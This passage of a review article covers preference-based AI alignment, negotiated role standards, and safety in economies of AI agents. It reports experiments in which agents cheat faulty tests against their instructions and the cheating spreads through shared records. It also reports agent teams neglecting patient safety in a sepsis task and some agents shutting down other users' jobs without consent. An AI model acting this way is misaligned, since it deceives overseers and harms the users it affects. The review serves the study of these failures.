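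A simpler fix would be to award 2 points for every request, so that any ten earn 20. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that balancing rewards across contexts might work. But the system's incentive depends on what it expects to earn. If it succeeds at 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, an easy request is worth 1.9 points and a hard one 1.2, so the system again has an incentive to steer users toward easy requests. Unranked contexts would make this constant rebalancing unnecessary, but nobody knows how to engineer them at scale. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores everything on one scale, which this remedy rules out. Thornley and colleagues (2024) have a training scheme for the shutdown case, but it may not apply to changes of context. A system with no reason to steer its users could still do so by accident.

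Developers could also avoid the problem by not building long-lived assistants. A system that handles each request separately gains nothing by influencing later requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, and consider reward learning acceptable for tools of this kind. They object to using it for assistants that work across many contexts and remember their users.

### Adding up preferences

The classic argument for summing preferences across people is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI system does too, and that they all share the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the system. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

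U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that people who did not know who they would be should consider each possibility equally likely. But equal weights mean little unless the utilities share a unit. Multiplying one person's utilities by 100 changes none of that person's choices, but it lets their utilities dominate the sum.

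Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the premise that people and AI systems must have complete preferences. They also argue that comparing utilities across people requires a further moral judgment. A defender can reply that people make such judgments all the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that one person's severe illness outweighs another's inconvenience in wearing a mask, but they point out that utility theory does not explain why.

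Developers already combine preferences when they pool the judgments of many annotators in RLHF. The result is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in the voters' rankings. If most annotators overlook a form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments will probably overlook it too. Most users might also say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but that does not settle whether a model should generate them. These cases are mainly objections to careless aggregation, since a developer could give more weight to the people most at risk or let copyright holders veto the copying.

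Two further objections concern a single powerful AI system that maximised humanity's combined preferences. First, inferring what everyone wants and coordinating production to match would take enormous amounts of information and computation, a difficulty economists have long raised against central planning. Second, anyone able to build such a system would have incentives to make it serve narrower interests, because companies need investors and must obey their governments. The first objection rules out exact maximisation, but a planner might still do well with an approximation.

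The political objection is harder to answer, but it is also a problem for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own proposal that the people affected negotiate the standards. A company that won't serve humanity impartially may not want to negotiate with everyone its product affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that negotiation requires less benevolence, because self-interested parties can all gain from shared rules. That is plausible for regulators and large customers, who can impose costs on a company, but much less plausible for people with no bargaining power.

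### Standards for a role

The authors propose that developers align each AI system with standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, one that does not presume to know what someone wants and admits when options are hard to compare. Such an assistant respects the person's values, leaves room for those values to change, and refuses to harm others. It would explain to the would-be emigrant what each choice involves and leave the decision to them. It would still learn the user's preferences, but would treat them as information about how to help.

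Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already does something like this. Annotators usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than say what they want for themselves. The model learns a standard from these comparisons.

This reading fits paid annotators with written criteria better than it fits training on users' thumbs-up ratings, where the person who receives the answer also judges it. The deceptive models that Carroll described in his talk were trained on such ratings. Even trained annotators can apply a standard poorly. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, warn that annotators without expertise reward fluency, confidence and length, so a model learns to look competent.

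*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the same reading of RLHF but adds that the data record people's judgments only at the time developers collect them. The deployed model keeps optimising for those judgments while its users and the world change. Standards can therefore go out of date just as preferences can, though people can revise a public standard openly.

### Who negotiates, and what if they disagree?

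*Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up role-based standards and calls for fair deliberation among stakeholders to justify them. Fair deliberation may still produce bad standards. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) notes that social norms can encode exclusion or domination, and that no conceptual framework can settle which norms should govern.

Kazeev and Phan also reject preferences as the target, but they object that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. In a place where bribery is normal, the parties might agree on an assistant that helps arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead train every system to be competent while meeting fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow local variation only where those standards are met.

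Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a partial answer, because they favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject, rather than simple bargains. People who bear the costs of corruption could reasonably reject a rule that permits it. But somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable, and that decision serves much the same purpose as the fixed floor. Kazeev and Phan, in turn, still rely on preferences. They defend their floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is very close to a considered preference.

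If the parties cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards they would agree to. Each group can run its own system if it has little effect on outsiders. If the effects are serious, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties will at least agree on minimal safety standards. Relying on hypothetical agreement gives power to whoever predicts it, since a company that claims to know what people would accept never has to ask them. Levine and colleagues, including Franklin, develop a version of contractualism for AI systems that, like people, must handle complex social situations with limited resources. These limits make shortcuts necessary, and an outsider may find it hard to check whether a shortcut leads to the agreement people would really make.

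Negotiated standards also depend on preferences, because people bargain for what they want. An AI system that has shaped what people want has therefore also influenced the standards they agree on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as evidence of people's values and want the parties to justify standards with reasons, which helps only if the parties can challenge those reasons. Negotiated standards more clearly improve the system's incentives. A system that must follow a rule set in advance by other people gains nothing by changing the user's mind, unless developers later revise the rule by polling the same users.

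### From preferences to written values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which has Franklin among its eight core contributors, extends the critique from AI systems to the institutions around them. In its main example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender system, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. The paper also departs from Franklin's 2022 work with Ashton, which relied on meta-preferences to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. It counts meta-preferences among the repairs that need moral judgments from outside the preference framework.

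Edelman and colleagues also criticize writing values down as plain text. When a student asks for answers to a take-home exam, a model told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts, and the instruction does not settle which. They propose "thick models of value", which would separate values from cravings and slogans and record how one value supports another. In one early method, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. It records what they think deserves attention, such as kindness or compassion, rather than their position on abortion. The interviewer might influence the values it collects, and the paper itself warns that long conversations with AI blur the line between what users want and what the model suggested. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

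One of their examples of values as text is OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version has much in common with the ideal of a good assistant. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The Spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

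Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the Spec that rejects both literal obedience and optimising for "immediate approval". The passage also warns against paternalism, saying that a model should not decide privately what a user truly wants or make choices on society's behalf. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's decision. This is more cautious than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' use of hypothetical agreement, though they would use it to set a system's standards, whereas the Spec's warning concerns what a model does on its own.

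The larger difference is who sets the standards. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described AI that more people can "help shape". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, but OpenAI keeps the final say after this consultation. The recipient of the angry email has no place in the chain of command, although the rules on harm offer some protection.

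Preferences still play a large part in the Spec. Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and the model should adapt its style to what people prefer. Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases. This supports Edelman and colleagues' complaint about plain text, because a list of values gives the least guidance when two of them conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

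## Safety in groups and economies of AI agents

Most of the work described so far concerns a single AI system and the people it affects. Since joining Google DeepMind, Franklin has also written about AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers and code to carry out tasks with some independence. Agents that each serve their own user well can still cause harm collectively, for instance if a thousand of them sell the same shares at once.

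### Four kinds of agent economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be designed or may arise without a plan. It may also be open to the human economy or sealed off from it, depending on how much events in one can affect the other. The table gives an example of each combination.

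| | Open to the human economy | Sealed off from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A supervised pilot in which agents manage a university campus's electricity | A test market where agents trade play money so that researchers can study crashes |
| **Unplanned** | Personal assistants that book and pay for their users' holidays | Agents that swap processing time for credits no shop or bank accepts |

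Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless something changes, the agent economy will be unplanned and open, with agents joining the existing economy. Companies are already releasing agents for their own purposes, and shared protocols let agents from different companies use one another's services. No single company or government controls how open this economy is. A company that kept its agents away from real customers and real money would probably lose business to one that didn't, so closing the market off would take agreement among many parties. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a completely sealed market would be useless, because its value comes from affecting the world outside. The practical choice is therefore which connections to allow.

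The main danger of an open market is contagion. Franklin and his co-authors cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers attribute to trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could step in. Agents that negotiate and pay could set off something similar in other markets. One proposed safeguard is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

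If agents hold credits worth £100 million and can exchange a total of only £1 million a day for real money, then in a panic they could withdraw only £1 million on the first day, which gives overseers time to act. But a firm that had counted on its credits to pay its staff would still be unable to pay them. Exchange controls slow a crisis, but they give less protection to people who depend more on the agent market.

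### Equal money and unequal agents

More capable agents may also negotiate better terms for their users, as they did in early studies cited by Tomašev and colleagues. Agents can bargain far more often than people, so small advantages could accumulate, and users who gain could buy still better agents.

Their remedy adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of agent currency, and the agents bid for shared resources such as processing time or access to data. The outcome is fair if it passes Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's resources and leftover currency to their own. Suppose Amira and Ben each start with 100 credits. Amira's agent pays 70 for a fast processing slot and Ben's pays 40 for a dataset, which leaves Amira with 30 credits and Ben with 60. The result passes if Amira values the slot at least 30 credits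 more than the dataset and Ben values it at most 30 credits more.

Equal budgets do not make agents equally capable. Ben's agent, for example, might have paid 40 for a dataset that nobody else wanted at any price. The authors concede that stronger agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of what they buy. The envy test does not detect this last advantage, since two users with identical bundles have nothing to envy, even if one user's agent does twice as much with the same processing time. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other arrangement.

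A bid also puts everything a user wants on a single scale. Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and others argued in 2024 that people's values often don't fit on one scale. The would-be emigrant in their example could not have named a price for political freedom. Tomašev and colleagues accept that markets don't capture every human need. Their auction makes the most sense for goods such as processing time, which people readily trade off against other goods.

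The same currency could reward agents for work towards a shared goal, such as cutting pollution. The authors call this a "mission economy", following the economist Mariana Mazzucato. They expect agents to be easier to coordinate than people, but report that missions have yet to deliver in many areas where governments and others have tried them. Critics say that missions favour chosen industries and have unintended effects. Agents could make the unintended effects worse by exploiting a badly specified goal. For example, agents paid for every unit of electricity a campus saves might switch off its laboratory freezers.

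All these schemes depend on knowing who is trading. Someone who registered a thousand false identities could collect a thousand starting endowments, so the authors suggest checking that each account belongs to a different person, perhaps with an iris scan. They would also give agents a portable reputation. A marketplace could sign a digital certificate stating that an agent had completed its past sales, and a buyer's agent could verify the signature, though this would prove only who issued the certificate, not that the agent did the work honestly.

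### General intelligence from many narrow agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argued that AGI might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this patchwork AGI. The idea has precedents, including Eric Drexler's 2019 account of advanced AI as a collection of limited services. Their main concern is safety, because developers can test a single system before release, but nobody may notice when a network becomes generally capable, especially if a better method of assigning tasks makes the change sudden.

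They give the example of a financial report. Agent A takes on the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends, and A combines the results. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone, but this is partly because each agent in the example has different tools. If A could search, read filings and run code, it might not need the others.

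People might divide the work anyway for economic reasons. The most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. The authors add that specialists may stay slightly cheaper even if the best models fall in price.

A slight saving is enough only if it exceeds the cost of coordination. If a general model produces the report for £1.00 and four specialists charge 20p each, the specialists save 20p. But if passing work between them and checking it costs another 30p, the general model is cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and expect the network to stay sparse if agents remain costly to connect.

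### Four layers of defence

The authors propose four layers of protection, because they expect any single measure to fail sometimes.

| Layer | What it should prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Chain reactions, and profit at others' expense | Automatic pauses when trading becomes erratic |
| Safety of each agent | Unreliable or easily hijacked agents entering the market | Tests before entry and a dependable way to stop an agent |
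| Monitoring and oversight | Unforeseen failures going unnoticed | Trained human overseers with the power to intervene |
| Regulation | Harm for which nobody answers, and excessive concentration of power | Legal liability for groups of agents, and compulsory insurance |

Market design comes first because it determines which actions benefit agents. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. The market could charge it a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for a new, verifiable one. Agents might also have to leave a deposit before risky work, which they would lose if they acted maliciously or carelessly. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. The authors hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, though this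 requires buyers who care whether an agent is certified.

The layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses a tenth of dangerous events and the failures are independent, all four miss one event in 10,000. If every layer misses the same events, all four miss one in ten. The layers could well share weaknesses, because the proposals rely on AI judges and AI overseers, which developers may build from the same models as the agents they check. The authors call for judges from independent bodies, which would help only if those bodies used different models.

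Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, since regulators can watch what agents do to one another but can't easily inspect a model's reasoning. This is plausible for payments and messages but less convincing for collusion because, as they note, pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. Both papers warn that planted online content could hijack agents.

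### Do stronger models change the argument?

*Distributional AGI Safety* cites a time horizon of under three hours for most models on software tasks as evidence that single agents still fall short. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure is now out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report rapid gains in public models and say that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. At that rate, a three-hour horizon would grow to 24 hours, or three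 working days, within a year. An agent that could often complete tasks of that length would have little need of three helper agents to write a financial report.

Models remain uneven. Newsroom America also reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A network can supply a skill that some models lack only if another member has it. If every model has poor judgment about research, connecting them may not help much. The authors allow for a network that hires people to do the missing work, but they admit that depending on people makes it a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

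Evidence on whether teams outperform single agents is mixed. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites one study in which a single agent often matched a team built from the same model, and another in which coordination made agents less accurate on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. It also cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, in which many agents worked together. That case shows that companies also use strong models in groups, but one company ran it, and Tomašev and colleagues worry most about unplanned networks.

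Stronger single models therefore weaken the prediction that general intelligence will arrive first as a patchwork. Group-level safety measures are still needed, because strong agents will also trade and work together. These measures would matter less if groups of capable, well-behaved agents reliably behaved well, but three recent sets of experiments suggest that they don't.

### Cheating that spreads

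*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the answer the test required.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those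 that saw only honest work.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that they also learn a working method from the record. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

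Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheat and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not persist there. Behaviour also depended on the model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts and spreads in ordinary use.

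These findings matter for the proposed markets, where a contract that pays automatically for work that passes a check would also accept work that cheated the check. The agent that cheated could then gain a good reputation. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for permanent records of what agents do. Overseers need these records, but if other agents can read them, the records may spread the conduct that overseers are trying to stop.

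### Nobody in charge of safety

Agents can also fail through neglect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

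Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger model will make a safer team, or predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent.

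Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the gap less well for the recommender.

Group chats, reviews of one another's work, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent with the authority to change any part of the program. The study covers only Claude agents that all shared a goal, so its remedies may not carry over to a market where agents work for rival users and no one can appoint a lead.

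### Separate agents for separate users

Paliskara and colleagues studied a more market-like setting. They gave each user a separate agent and compared the group with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message one another. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best achievable, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who got a timely appointment without another patient permanently losing theirs.

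| Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software changes | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. This usually coincided with a higher total score, so a market that measured only total value might reward it.

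Simple rules removed much of the damage. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the separate agents' success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. For group orders, the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 agents had failed. The agents honoured the request in 45.5% of plain reruns, and in 73.1% when the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. These results suggest that market design can make agents behave better, but a fix that worked in one setting did not always work in another. Putting one agent in charge improved the use of the computing budget, while letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference to group orders.

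### Passing work down a chain

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a task should include settling who has authority over it and who answers for the result. They worry about long chains of agents that pass work along. If each agent carries out any request that breaks no firm rule, a small misunderstanding at the top can be passed down the whole chain. They want agents to question requests that look permissible but are unclear in context, and to ask a person where necessary.

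Such questions interrupt work. If each agent in a chain of ten stopped to ask a person 5% of the time, about 40% of tasks would stop at least once. The authors would reserve the strictest controls for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a deleted database, which would reduce the number of interruptions. The sepsis experiment also suggests that asking every agent to be vigilant may not be enough, and that someone needs to be responsible for the whole result.

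### What nobody has tried

None of the three sets of experiments tested an agent economy like the one Franklin and his co-authors propose. The agents did not have a separate currency, equal endowments, deposits, insurance or portable reputations. Tomašev and colleagues cite early proof-of-concept work on auctions between agents, which gave good results when the agents could foresee the consequences of conceding. They recommend supervised pilots before anyone builds larger markets. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

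The shared computing budget would be a good place to start. Researchers could give every user's agent the same number of credits, auction the processing time, and compare the outcome with that of a lead agent or a single coordinator. They could also give some users a much weaker model to test whether equal credits protect them, which is the auction's main purpose.
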